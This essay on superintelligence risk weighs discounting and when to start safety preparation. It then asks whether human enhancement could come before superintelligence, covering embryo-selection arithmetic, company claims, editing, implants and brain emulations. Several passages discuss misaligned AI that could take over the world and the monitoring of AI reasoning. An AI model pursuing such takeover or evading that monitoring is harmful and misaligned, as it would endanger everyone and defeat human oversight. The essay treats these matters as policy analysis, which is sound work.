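Ng's nearer problem was unemployment, and Etzioni added bias in criminal sentencing and credit scoring. One way to defend their priorities is to discount the future, counting a harm for less the later it comes. At 3% a year, a harm 40 years away counts for 31% of the same harm today. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people 40 years from now amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which discounting reduces to about 245 million. That is still far worse than most competing problems.

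If the catastrophe were 300 years away, as Ng imagined, the same rate would reduce it to the equivalent of about 110,000 deaths today, roughly the number of people killed on the world's roads each month. So a 3% discount rate could justify ignoring a danger that is centuries away, but not one that is decades away. It is also doubtful that anyone should discount deaths this way. Economists discount money because people can invest it and because future generations will probably be richer, but dying in 2066 will be no less bad for the person who dies than dying today. Many of the people at risk in 2066 are already alive.

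The fourth premise also compares whole problems, but the practical question is where the next researcher or the next million dollars would do the most good. Even if unemployment were the more important problem overall, the next researcher might do more good working on superintelligence if thousands of people already worked on unemployment and only a few dozen on superintelligence. In 2014 Hawking and his co-authors complained that little serious research on the danger was happening outside a few non-profit institutes. Ng could reasonably spend his own career on speech recognition, but that didn't mean nobody should work on the risk.

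Etzioni, like Richards and colleagues, also objected that this kind of worry resembles Pascal's wager. *Response to Oren Etzioni* replies that people insure their houses and wear seat belts against dangers much less likely than the early arrival of AGI. This answers the objection for anyone who accepts that comparison of probabilities, but it doesn't show what share of effort the risk deserves.

People who worry about superintelligence can also overstate how much of the world's effort it deserves. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it, since other dangers would remain. Anyone who wants the risk from superintelligence to take priority over everything else has to explain why the future would be safe once that risk had passed. Spending some effort on it doesn't require that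 explanation, because protecting the eight billion people alive today is reason enough.

### What waiting costs

Suppose superintelligence will arrive eventually and the median date is 40 years away, with a 10% chance of arrival spread evenly over the first ten years and a 40% chance spread evenly over the following thirty. Suppose also that preparation takes fifteen years, and that the chance of extinction is 5% if people have finished preparing when superintelligence arrives and 20% if they haven't.

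| When preparation starts | When it is finished | Chance superintelligence arrives first | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 15 | 17% | 7.5% |
| In 10 years | Year 25 | 30% | 9.5% |
| In 25 years | Year 40 | 50% | 12.5% |
| At a warning 5 years before arrival | Too late | 100% | 20% |

Each year of delay raises the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, or 16 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. The most likely outcome is still that superintelligence is more than 25 years away and a ten-year delay does no harm. Someone who planned only for the median date could start in year 25 and expect to finish just in time, but would have an even chance of being too late.

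In effect, the last row describes waiting for certainty. Ord thinks the uncertainty about dates is very unlikely to go away until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left. He compares a minister who picks whichever credible date is most convenient to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Waiting would still be right in some cases. If we could count on a clear warning at least fifteen years ahead, nobody would need to start before it came, because without one we would know there was still time. Waiting also makes sense if it shortens the work by more than the length of the wait. Suppose research becomes ten times as productive in ten years, as Ord's estimate for specific research suggests. Fifteen years of work would then take a year and a half, so people who waited would finish after eleven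 and a half years instead of fifteen, and the chance of superintelligence arriving first would fall from 17% to 12%. But if the wait only cut the work from fifteen years to eight, they would finish after eighteen years, three years later than if they had started now.

Yudkowsky himself gives a reason to expect large gains of this kind. He estimated in 2017 that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks five years earlier. He meant this as a warning that AGI might come sooner than it seems, but better tools should help safety researchers too. Still, not everyone should stop work for ten years, because someone has to build the tools and train the people. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* similarly argues that putting off all the work that would be useful on long timelines would leave people worse off later.

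In the example, even starting the fifteen-year programme today would give no protection if superintelligence arrived within ten years, though it would help if superintelligence arrived somewhat later. The 10% chance of an early arrival is a reason to look for measures that would help within a few years, even if they are less thorough.

### If the date is close

Some forecasters now expect superintelligence within a few years. If they are right, very little of Ng's argument holds. The first premise is false, and the second is weaker because the first superintelligence would probably resemble systems that researchers can already study. Any warning we were going to get has probably already come. The fourth premise still has some force, since a government has other things to pay for, but it can no longer leave superintelligence to its successors.

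If the timeline is short, people may make the opposite excuse, that it is too late to prepare. With the figures in the example, a society that waited for a warning five years before the event could go straight from "too early" to "too late". Anyone who thought in 2016 that it was too early to work on the problem, and now thinks it is too late, should be able to say when the right time was.

The claim that it is too late to prepare depends on preparation being useless until it is complete, as in the simplified example. In practice, preparation consists of separate measures, some of which can be taken quickly. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, Ord argues for an immediate ban on AI systems whose step-by-step reasoning people can't monitor. That would need political agreement, but not fifteen years of research. He also thinks that a ban on superintelligence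 and a treaty between the United States and China are possible. Agreements like these could delay superintelligence, which would give slower work time to finish.

Setting the risk aside because the date seems distant also assumes more confidence about the date than anyone should have. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of science and technology. His median date for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and he sees a one in five chance that transformative AI will come first, so starting one still has about 80% of the expected value it would have without that risk. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time once they allow for AI's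 arrival.

Ord therefore wants governments, universities and civil society to do more about an early arrival, which they are least ready for. He worries that people who already work on AI risk may be making the opposite mistake by neglecting slow projects such as training students and founding new fields. They would also need different plans for different dates. If transformative AI comes in 2028, the American president and the leading companies will probably be the same as now. By 2035 the leading companies may have failed, China may make the best chips, and mass unemployment may have made voters willing to accept rules that no government would propose today.

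## What would change if human enhancement came first

Some people accept that superintelligence is dangerous but expect humans to become more intelligent before anyone builds one. Parents might choose embryos by a genetic score, doctors might edit genes or prescribe drugs, and engineers might connect brains to computers or run copies of brains on them. Whether any of this could happen in time is a separate matter, so suppose for now that it does. People who find the prospect reassuring may have any of five claims in mind:

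1. **Smarter people would solve alignment.** They would work out how to give a superintelligence good goals before anyone built one.
2. **Enhanced people would keep pace with machines.** AI would improve, but so would we, and it would never get far enough ahead to overpower us.
3. **People would merge with machines.** Brain implants would make AI part of us, so there would be no separate party to fear.
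4. **Abundant human talent would weaken the motive to build AI.** Human geniuses would provide the cures and inventions that people now hope to get from machines.
5. **Enhanced humans or emulations would themselves be the first superintelligence.** They would start out with human values, which an AI might lack.

Human enhancement could let people solve alignment even if machines later left them far behind. Smarter people would only need to finish that work before the first superintelligence arrived, whereas keeping pace with machines would require them to go on improving for as long as machines did.

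### The case for enhancing people first

In his 2014 article in The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that the most attractive path to machine superintelligence might be to enhance human biology first, for example by genetic engineering, while also improving institutions. He expected smarter people to make faster progress in computer science, so machines would overtake us sooner. He still thought it better on balance for more competent people to oversee the transition, even if it came somewhat earlier.

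Bostrom's general rule is to slow down technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that reduce it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the arguments in his book, derives opposite conclusions about enhancement from this rule. Enhancement is itself a path to superintelligence, which is a reason to slow it down, but it would also help people solve the control problem, which is a reason to speed it up. The rule can't settle the question without an estimate of which effect is larger.

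In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) agreed that smarter humans would make safe AI easier, but refused to rely on them. He feared that biological enhancement would be too slow, leaving anyone who had put off work on safe AI without an alternative. He also thought enhancement would have to do more than raise an average person to the level of a Nobel laureate, since it might be easier to recruit someone already that brilliant. This standard seems too strict, because a hundred such people might solve a problem that one could not.

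Yudkowsky has since become keener on human intelligence amplification ("HIA"). In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025) reports that Yudkowsky now sees it as perhaps the main way to escape the risk from AI, assuming people first manage to delay AI. Benson-Tilsen works on amplification himself, and wrote the essay partly to test whether he should be doing that work.

He argues that extra intelligence should help AI safety more than it helps AI research in general. It is easier to make an AI that wreaks havoc than one that benefits people, just as it is easier to cut a patient open than to know where to cut, what to do next and how to look after the patient afterwards. Having only one attempt makes the good outcome harder still. Researchers trying to build a powerful AI can try again when an experiment fails, so persistence can partly replace insight. But a team trying to make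 a superintelligence safe may not survive its first failure, so it has to understand the problem in advance.

This argument is reasonable for the huge training runs behind recent AI progress, which need money and chips as well as ideas. It is weaker for research into new kinds of AI, which also depends on difficult ideas. It is also weaker if experiments on today's systems can show how to align stronger ones, because alignment researchers could then learn by trial and error too.

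### The reversal test

Many people have a hunch that making everyone cleverer would turn out badly. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a way to check whether such a hunch is just a preference for things as they are:

1. Someone judges that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether lowering it would have good consequences.
3. If they think that would be bad too, they are treating the present level as a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse.
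4. A quantity that can take many values usually has few local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if we happened to be at one.
5. They therefore owe an explanation. If they have none, we should suspect status quo bias.

Status quo bias is common. In one study that Bostrom and Ord cite, researchers offered Californian electricity customers several combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group received. In that other group, 58.3% preferred to keep the less reliable service.

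An opponent of enhancement can argue that evolution may have tuned our intelligence, as it tuned the size of our hearts. But it did so when food was scarce and a baby's large head could kill the mother, and it selected for reproduction, not for good lives. An opponent can also argue that adapting to smarter people might take more effort than it is worth, as switching to metric units might for the United States. Bostrom and Ord reply that a society would have to adapt only once but would benefit permanently. Others object that the results are unpredictable, to which Bostrom and Ord answer that surprises can also be good. Australopithecines debating whether to acquire human intelligence, for example, could hardly have foreseen literature or music.

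Their "double reversal test" tries to answer all these objections at once. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, and everyone takes a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will become smarter than they ever were. Almost nobody would think we should add more poison to prevent this. But leaving the water alone has the same result as enhancing people who were never poisoned, so enhancement seems good as well.

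Neither test proves that enhancement is safe. Bostrom and Ord assume a medically safe and affordable method, and say people can often meet the test's challenge. They also accept that the test is less conclusive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. Benson-Tilsen is considering gains of 30 to 50 IQ points. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord missed a way of meeting the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought.

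The test is also less convincing when applied to AI risk alone. Benson-Tilsen asks whether making many people less smart would reduce existential risk, answers no, and infers that making them smarter probably would. But a critic could answer yes. If everyone lost 30 IQ points tomorrow, AI research would probably slow drastically. The danger from superintelligence this century would fall, even though we would be worse at curing diseases and at nearly everything else. A critic who believes this passes the test without having to claim that our present intelligence is optimal.

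The reply about transition costs also fails here, because it assumes that society survives to enjoy the permanent benefits. If people built superintelligence while institutions were still adjusting to enhanced humans, the transition could end in extinction. Our refusal to poison the water is also weak evidence about whether smarter people would make an AI race safer. Poisoning people is wrong, and we would refuse to do it even if we knew it would slow a dangerous race.

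### Faster alignment and faster AI

In 2009 Bostrom wrote that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If so, enhancement should speed up research on both AI and alignment, and the danger depends on which speeds up more.

Suppose a project would take *T* years without enhancement, that a share *f* of that time goes on finding ideas, and that enhanced people find ideas *k* times as fast. The rest of the time goes on things like building chip factories, which enhancement leaves unchanged. The project now takes

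*T* × (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

years. In the table below, superintelligence is 20 years away without enhancement and a reliable way of aligning it is 30 years away. Enhanced people find ideas three times as fast, and finding ideas takes up 80% of alignment work.

| Share of AI development spent finding ideas | Superintelligence arrives | Alignment is ready | Alignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 years late |
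| 80% | Year 9.3 | Year 14 | 4.7 years late |
| 60% | Year 12 | Year 14 | 2 years late |
| 30% | Year 16 | Year 14 | 2 years early |

Enhancement gets alignment finished in time only if AI development depends much less on new ideas than alignment does. Benson-Tilsen points out in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which collects the arguments against his own position, that if both speed up equally, alignment still finishes too late. But it is late by fewer years, so a five-year pause would be enough where ten years were needed before. This is a good reason to want both enhancement and a pause.

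The table also assumes that enhancement makes people equally better at AI research and alignment research. Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons to doubt this. AI researchers have many experiments to run and can tell what works. They can also divide the work among many people, and a new training method combines easily with other ideas. Alignment researchers have to learn a long list of reasons why earlier approaches fail before they can usefully look for a new one. They may also need patience and a readiness to find fault with their own ideas, which a high IQ doesn't guarantee. If enhancement made people only one and a half times as fast at finding ideas about alignment, alignment would be ready in year 22, six years late even in the table's most favourable case.

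He also thinks alignment benefits mostly from extremely clever people, while AI research benefits from large numbers of fairly clever ones as well. So it matters whether enhancement produces a few geniuses or many capable engineers.

Regulation may speed up least. Politicians already have the arguments about AI but need time to absorb them, negotiate with one another and deal with everything else. If AI researchers became much faster while regulators stayed the same, the researchers might become too fast for anyone to police effectively, a situation Benson-Tilsen compares to tax evasion.

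On the other hand, he argues that smarter AI researchers would be more likely to understand the danger and stop. For example, someone who is comfortable with exponential growth worries as soon as they see the first thousand cases of a disease. If many people were obviously cleverer than today's AI researchers, knew more about AI, and nearly all said it must not be built, the researchers would find it harder to dismiss them as ignorant.

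The record so far isn't encouraging. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has warned of extinction, but companies are still racing to develop AI. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimates that several million people have IQs above 145, notes that almost none of them work on AI risk, and infers that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic good sense. That inference is too strong, because almost none of those people work on any given problem. A better test would compare people who have studied the arguments to see whether the more intelligent ones are more worried, but the commenter offers no evidence on that.

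### Keeping pace and merging

Few people, even among advocates of enhancement, think it would let humans keep pace with machines. Bostrom rejects the idea in an article in The Conversation because machines have far higher physical limits than even an enhanced brain. A company can copy a trained AI onto thousands of computers in a day, while educating a gifted child takes twenty years.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that enhanced humans could not keep pace with AI in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, when Ford introduced the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible, but nobody was going to build one before the car. They still favour augmentation, because smarter people might find another way to avoid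 the danger from AI, but say it is no substitute for halting AI research.

People usually imagine merging with machines through brain implants. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that people will connect their brains to computers and share in the machines' progress. Elon Musk co-founded the implant company Neuralink partly with this in mind. Implants already let some paralysed people type and move a cursor, but helping a healthy person think better is much harder. *SRG 4*, another set of notes from the reading group on Bostrom's book, gives Bostrom's reasons for doubting that implants would produce superintelligence. Surgery is risky, our eyes already take in information well, and the brain's own processing would probably still limit us. We also couldn't easily download knowledge, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

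Even a perfect brain implant would not avoid the alignment problem, because the machine would reliably do what the person wanted only if somebody had already aligned it. If the machine had harmful goals, the implant would give it direct access to someone's brain. The human would also contribute less as the machine improved. In chess, teams of people and computers could beat computers alone for some years, until the programs became so strong that human advice rarely helped. A person who insisted on approving every decision would slow the combined system down, and competitors who dropped that step would gain an advantage.

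One commenter on *SRG 4* argues that an organisation of people using ever better AI has no upper limit on its intelligence. Another replies that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The reply seems right, and it applies equally to implants.

### Less reason to build AI

Benson-Tilsen thinks that if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, people would have less reason to gamble on AI, and companies would find it harder to justify building it. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI research and negotiating treaties. He points to a centuries-long trend towards better health, more leisure and less war as evidence that abundance makes societies kinder.

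But that same trend produced nuclear weapons and AI. The richest countries build the most advanced systems, and more wealth means more money for chips. An AI that did a genius's work for a few dollars an hour would be profitable no matter how many human geniuses there were. Governments would still want it for their armies if they thought their rivals might get it.

The claim is much stronger for people who want superintelligence because they don't want to die. Bostrom's 2026 calculations favour short delays mainly because people die during the wait, and he accepts that better medicine could justify waiting decades. Enhanced biologists who slowed ageing would remove one of the best arguments for haste, even if they couldn't match a superintelligence at anything else.

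Benson-Tilsen also suspects that some gifted children turn to AI because they were bored at school and bullied by other children, and that they would find better things to do if they had more people like themselves around. He gives no data and says the proportion could be 4% or 40%.

### Enhanced humans as the superintelligence

According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thinks genetic technology might eventually produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. A commenter there adapts Good's intelligence explosion argument to people, arguing that a person who far surpassed everyone else at every intellectual activity would also be better at improving people, and could produce still better ones. The commenter keeps Good's condition about docility.

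An intelligence explosion driven by human enhancement would be slow. If each generation took 25 years to grow up and design the next, four rounds of improvement would take a century. One person also couldn't master every field, however clever they were. Ordinary people would have time to see what was happening and respond, which they might not have with a self-improving machine.

Enhanced humans would also begin with something like our moral instincts, though they might lose them. Yudkowsky warned that the brain did not evolve to be modified, and that small changes in its chemistry can cause madness. Even a sane enhanced person with bad intentions might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. Their values could also drift without any brain damage, if being far cleverer than those around them made them overconfident, or if they turned against a society that persecuted them.

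### Emulations and the second transition

Whole brain emulation could be much faster. In the method Bostrom describes in The Conversation, engineers would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices, photograph them under microscopes and reconstruct the network of neurons on a computer. Once the emulation worked, they could copy it and run it faster than a living brain.

*Superintelligence 27* lists three reasons why emulations might be safer than AI, with Bostrom's doubts about each. We understand human behaviour better than a machine's, but that understanding might not extend to modified emulations. Emulations might inherit human values, but a copy good enough to do useful work might not preserve the person's character, and humans are often unkind anyway. Emulations might also lead to a slower transition, but that would make competition between several powers more likely.

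Trying to make emulations could also produce AI by accident. Bostrom thinks the research would probably lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which uses some of the brain's methods without copying a person. He considers this one of the more dangerous routes to AI because programmers could get it to work without fully understanding it. *If Anyone Builds It* raises a similar worry about brain implants, because partly understanding how the brain stores thoughts might help AI researchers before it helped doctors.

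If emulations did come first, people or emulations might still build a more powerful AI later. This second transition could be safer than going straight to AI, since fast, clever emulations would be closer in ability to whatever they had to control. But humanity would have to survive both transitions. If the emulation transition carries a risk *p* and the later AI transition a risk *q*, the total is

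1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 10% risk. If developing emulations first carries a 4% risk and the later AI a 5% risk, the total is 8.8%, which is slightly better. If emulations were less helpful and the later risk were 8%, the total would be 11.7%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that emulation research instead leads to poorly understood AI with a 20% risk. The total in the first case then rises from 8.8% to about 12%, which is worse than going straight to AI.

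According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but he is unsure whether it would reduce the combined risk of both transitions. He finds emulation more attractive if one expects humans to fail at the control problem and worries less about spillover.

### Ability without wisdom

*HIA and X-risk part 2* includes a thought experiment about a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. This would be fairly harmless if the child also gained an adult's self-control, and disastrous otherwise. Enhancement is likely to target whatever people can measure, which mostly means IQ, and high IQ doesn't ensure good judgement.

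The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued since 2008 that cognitive enhancement could be dangerous because more people would be able to make weapons of mass destruction, and a tiny malicious minority might then be enough to destroy everyone. They therefore call for research into moral enhancement, which would use drugs, genetics or other means to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

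Benson-Tilsen and Persson and Savulescu all start from the fact that doing harm is easier than doing good, but they reach nearly opposite conclusions. Benson-Tilsen infers that we need more intelligence to do good, while Persson and Savulescu infer that more intelligence would put harm within more people's reach. Making the best team more capable helps if that team can solve alignment for everyone, but making every team more capable is dangerous if any reckless team can build a superintelligence first. Both conditions may hold, in which case safety researchers would need either to finish first or to have help from governments that could restrain the other teams.

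Moral enhancement has its own problems. No known drug or gene therapy reliably makes people behave better, and people disagree about what better behaviour is. The philosopher John Harris has objected that some forms of moral enhancement would take away our freedom to do wrong, without which doing right has less value. The people who most need it might also refuse it. And it may be the wrong remedy for the risk from AI, because many developers already want to cure diseases and end poverty. If they underestimate the danger of their systems, making them kinder won't correct the mistake and could make them hurry.

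Benson-Tilsen responds that wisdom and good judgement are difficult cognitive tasks that extra brainpower would help with. This is partly true, since a cleverer person can see more of an action's consequences, but they still have to care about them.

### Unequal access

Bostrom and Ord also apply their test to the objection that if only the rich can afford enhancement, it would be better for nobody to have it. They ask whether society would improve if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage, and whether it would have been better to teach nobody to read when only elites had schooling. They add that a government could make enhancement cheap through public health care instead of banning it.

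These replies deal fairly well with inequality as a reason to forbid enhancement, but less well with the concentration of power. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a small group with sole access to an empowering technology might escape the rules that bind everyone else, so he favours wide access. But wide access wouldn't guarantee equal uptake. He notes in the sequel that the first people to use a controversial technology might be unusually reckless or hostile to regulation, and might raise their children to be the same. Countries that allowed enhancement despite international pressure might also ignore agreements on AI.

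### Two test cases

Suppose there were a thousand more exceptional researchers, but companies and governments competed as hard as they do now. If the newcomers chose jobs the way today's researchers do, far more would work on making AI powerful than on making it safe. But alignment is a much smaller field, so even a few of them might matter more there. For example, 30 newcomers would expand a field of 600 by 5%, while 300 would expand a field of 30,000 by 1%. Alignment may also benefit most from exceptional people, so safety research might well speed up more than AI research.

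Even so, the risk probably wouldn't fall much, because competing companies would use some of the extra safety to move faster. It might even rise, because the enhanced people who joined AI companies would also bring research taste, which the AI Futures Project considers the most important skill once machines can do the coding, and each of them could direct many AI agents. The risk would fall clearly if most of the thousand enhanced people worked on alignment, or refused to build superintelligence and persuaded others to do the same, but that would change the competition from what it is now.

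A moderate gain across the whole population, say 10 IQ points, would produce far more than a thousand exceptional people. In a country of 100 million where IQ averages 100 and follows the usual bell curve, the number of people scoring above 160 would rise from about 3,200 to about 43,000, and the number above 145 from about 135,000 to 980,000. AI companies would therefore have far more talent to hire than in the first case, but the voters, civil servants and politicians who might restrain them would also be more capable.

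The twentieth century is a rough precedent for human enhancement. *SRG 4* notes that average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade for much of it. People in that century invented nuclear weapons and the computer, but they also eradicated smallpox and agreed to protect the ozone layer. It is hard to tell from this whether a smarter population handles dangerous technology better, partly because nobody is sure how far the higher scores reflect better thinking outside the tests.

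The risk is more likely to fall in the second case, provided that the gain reaches living adults in most of the countries that matter. The institutions that control AI would then improve along with the laboratories. If the gain came only through embryo selection, laboratories would benefit decades before governments did, since scientists often do important work by 30 and heads of government are usually in their fifties or sixties. For about a generation, enhanced researchers would work under unenhanced governments, and the risk could rise before it fell. Any limits on AI would have to last until the enhanced generation was old enough to run those governments.

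## Whether human enhancement could arrive before superintelligence

Enhancement can help with superintelligence only if the enhanced people are old enough to do research or govern before anyone builds it. Methods that work on embryos are the furthest advanced, but embryos take decades to become researchers. A method that worked on adults could help much sooner, but nobody has a good one. Drugs such as modafinil give healthy people small gains at best.

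### The arithmetic of embryo selection

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. With embryo selection, parents choose which embryo to transfer using a genetic score that predicts a trait. No common genetic variant has much influence on intelligence, so a score for intelligence adds up thousands of tiny effects, which researchers estimate from the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people.

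The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

*i* × *s* × *a*.

The first factor, *i*, is how many standard deviations the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. For ten draws it is about 1.54. The second, *s*, is the standard deviation of genetic values among sibling embryos. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 225. If genes account for half of that, and siblings have half the genetic variance of the whole population, the genetic variance among siblings is about 56 and *s* is 7.5 points. The third, *a*, is the score's accuracy, measured by its correlation with those genetic values.

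Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom used a spread of 7.5 points in a paper announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New Paper* (2013) and published the following year. Selecting among ten embryos with a perfectly accurate score gives a gain of 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 IQ points. With an accuracy of 0.32, meaning the score captures a tenth of the genetic variance among siblings, the gain is about 3.7 points.

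| Embryos | Perfect score | Accuracy 0.32 | Accuracy 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 6.0 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 7.8 | 15.1 |

Doubling the accuracy doubles the gain, but choosing from 100 embryos instead of ten raises it by only 63%. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favour of genetic enhancement, gives similar figures of about 6 points for ten embryos and 10.5 for 100. It concludes that choosing from more embryos will never produce extraordinary children.

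Even ten embryos is optimistic, since a typical IVF cycle yields about five usable ones. The best embryo may also fail to implant. If each transfer has a 50% chance of producing a baby, and the parents try the embryos from best to worst until one succeeds, the gain from ten embryos falls from 7.2 points to about 5.2.

### What companies claim and what critics accept

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) tested embryo selection on simulated embryos in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. They took DNA from a study of young Greek men, paired the men at random as if they were couples, and simulated ten embryos for each pair. The best available polygenic score explained 4.3% of the differences in IQ. Choosing the embryo with the highest score gained about 3 IQ points on average with ten embryos and 2.5 with five.

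The result for any one child is much less certain than the average. Karavani and colleagues calculated that even if the score explained 15% of the differences in IQ, average parents who chose the best of ten embryos could expect a child with an IQ anywhere between 88 and 125. The child would have about a one in four chance of scoring below the population average. They also compared scores for height with the actual heights of grown children in 28 large families, and the child with the highest score usually wasn't the tallest.

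Companies now claim more than twice the gain that Karavani and colleagues found. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes a model that the American start-up Nucleus presented in September 2026. Nucleus expects the best of ten embryos to be 7.2 IQ points above the average. It also gives a difference of 14.3 points between the best and worst, but this overstates the gain from selection, because parents who don't select would get an average embryo, not the worst one.

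The 7.2 points are calculated correctly from Nucleus's claim that its score explains about 19% of the cognitive differences it examined among siblings. That implies a correlation of 0.44 with IQ and an accuracy of about 0.62 in the formula. The dispute is about whether the score explains that much.

A genetic score can predict intelligence well among strangers for reasons that don't help anyone choose between siblings. If the DNA of rich and poor families differs slightly, a score may pick up those differences and appear to predict intelligence when it partly predicts wealth. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 survey of the companies, explains that researchers therefore have to check scores on pairs of siblings. Nucleus did this with about 40,000 siblings in UK Biobank, a large health database, but all of them had European ancestry.

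*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that even an ideal polygenic score of the usual kind would explain only about 14% of the differences in IQ. Selecting the best of ten embryos would then add at most 6 IQ points, less than the average difference of 8 points between two tests taken by the same person a month apart. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern puts the limit at 9 points because he thinks common genetic variants can explain a third of the differences.

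Part of this disagreement comes from imprecise tests. UK Biobank's reasoning test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so the results partly reflect luck, which a genetic score can't predict. If the tests behind the 14% limit were equally noisy, the limit for real ability would be about 23%, and the best of ten embryos could gain nearly 8 points. Nucleus's 19% is plausible if it allows for noise in the test, but suspiciously high if it refers to the raw results.

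Researchers at a rival company tested its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings. Their results imply a gain from ten embryos of 5.8 points on the raw test, or 7.4 after the same correction. They kept the details of their method secret. One reviewer strongly recommended rejecting the paper for this reason, and the journal's editor accepted that outsiders can't verify the score's accuracy. The score was about two-thirds as effective for African Americans as for European Americans, so the corrected gain for African Americans' children would be about 5 points.

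Another difficulty is that nobody fully understands what the scores measure. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* discusses a UK Biobank analysis in which genetic variants linked to higher intelligence in children who carried them tended to be linked to lower intelligence when only the parents did. The essay suggests that some unknown bias is more likely than the same variants really having opposite effects in parents and children, and that this bias could distort the scores too.

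No company has followed children born from selected embryos to adulthood, so every claimed gain comes from a model. On 11 September 2026 an American advertising watchdog, the National Advertising Division, concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. It recommended that the company change or drop some of its claims, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) says that clinics should not yet offer polygenic scores for embryos as a service, even to prevent disease, and that nobody should use them to select for traits such as intelligence.

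These objections have not stopped sales. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) shows that Nucleus was still offering predictions of intelligence in December. According to an opinion piece in Live Science (2026), there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be, and misleading advertising has few consequences in practice. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes a divide among scientists over the technology. A gain of 3 to 7 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos seems a reasonable estimate for parents of European ancestry, but the upper end depends on figures that only the companies can check.

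A gain of that size would hardly affect AI research. Suppose 10,000 couples of average intelligence use embryo selection each year, and it raises their children's IQs by 7.2 points. The number of children with IQs above 145 would rise from about 14 to about 59 a year, and few of the extra 45 would choose to work on AI safety.

### Stronger genetic methods

Breeders get large changes by selecting over many generations, which would take centuries in people. Iterated embryo selection would produce those generations in the laboratory. Scientists would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, make new embryos from those, and repeat the process. Only the last embryo would become a child. Shulman and Bostrom thought ordinary embryo selection might have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years, and that eggs and sperm made from stem cells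 could allow very large changes.

The main obstacle to iterated embryo selection is making human eggs and sperm that work. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the EA Forum, reports that forecasters on Metaculus at one point gave 2036 as the median date for the first birth using such cells. One birth would show that the cells were safe enough to produce a child, but errors could build up when the process is repeated several times. Public opinion is another obstacle, as surveys have found that 13% to 28% of people approve of testing embryos for intelligence. The entry notes that attitudes to IVF were about as negative before the first IVF baby was born in 1978 and improved dramatically afterwards.

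Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants will inherit. It could add helpful variants that neither parent has, so it isn't limited by the variation among siblings. But a score can predict well using markers that are only near the variants that matter, and editing those markers does nothing. If a useful edit adds a fifth of a point and half the edits hit the wrong variant, a gain of 30 points would take 300 edits. Each edit could also damage something else.

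Nobody is close to enhancing people by editing embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos in which he had tried to change a single gene, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. In 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced research on editing embryos to prevent disease. The same year, several professional bodies for gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on using edited embryos to have children. The United States has effectively blocked clinical trials since 2015 through a clause in the drug regulator's budget. D'Agostino wrote in *Optimized Offspring* (September 2026) that the effects of embryo editing on the species were still unclear, but that some families were already buying possible genetic advantages that others couldn't afford.

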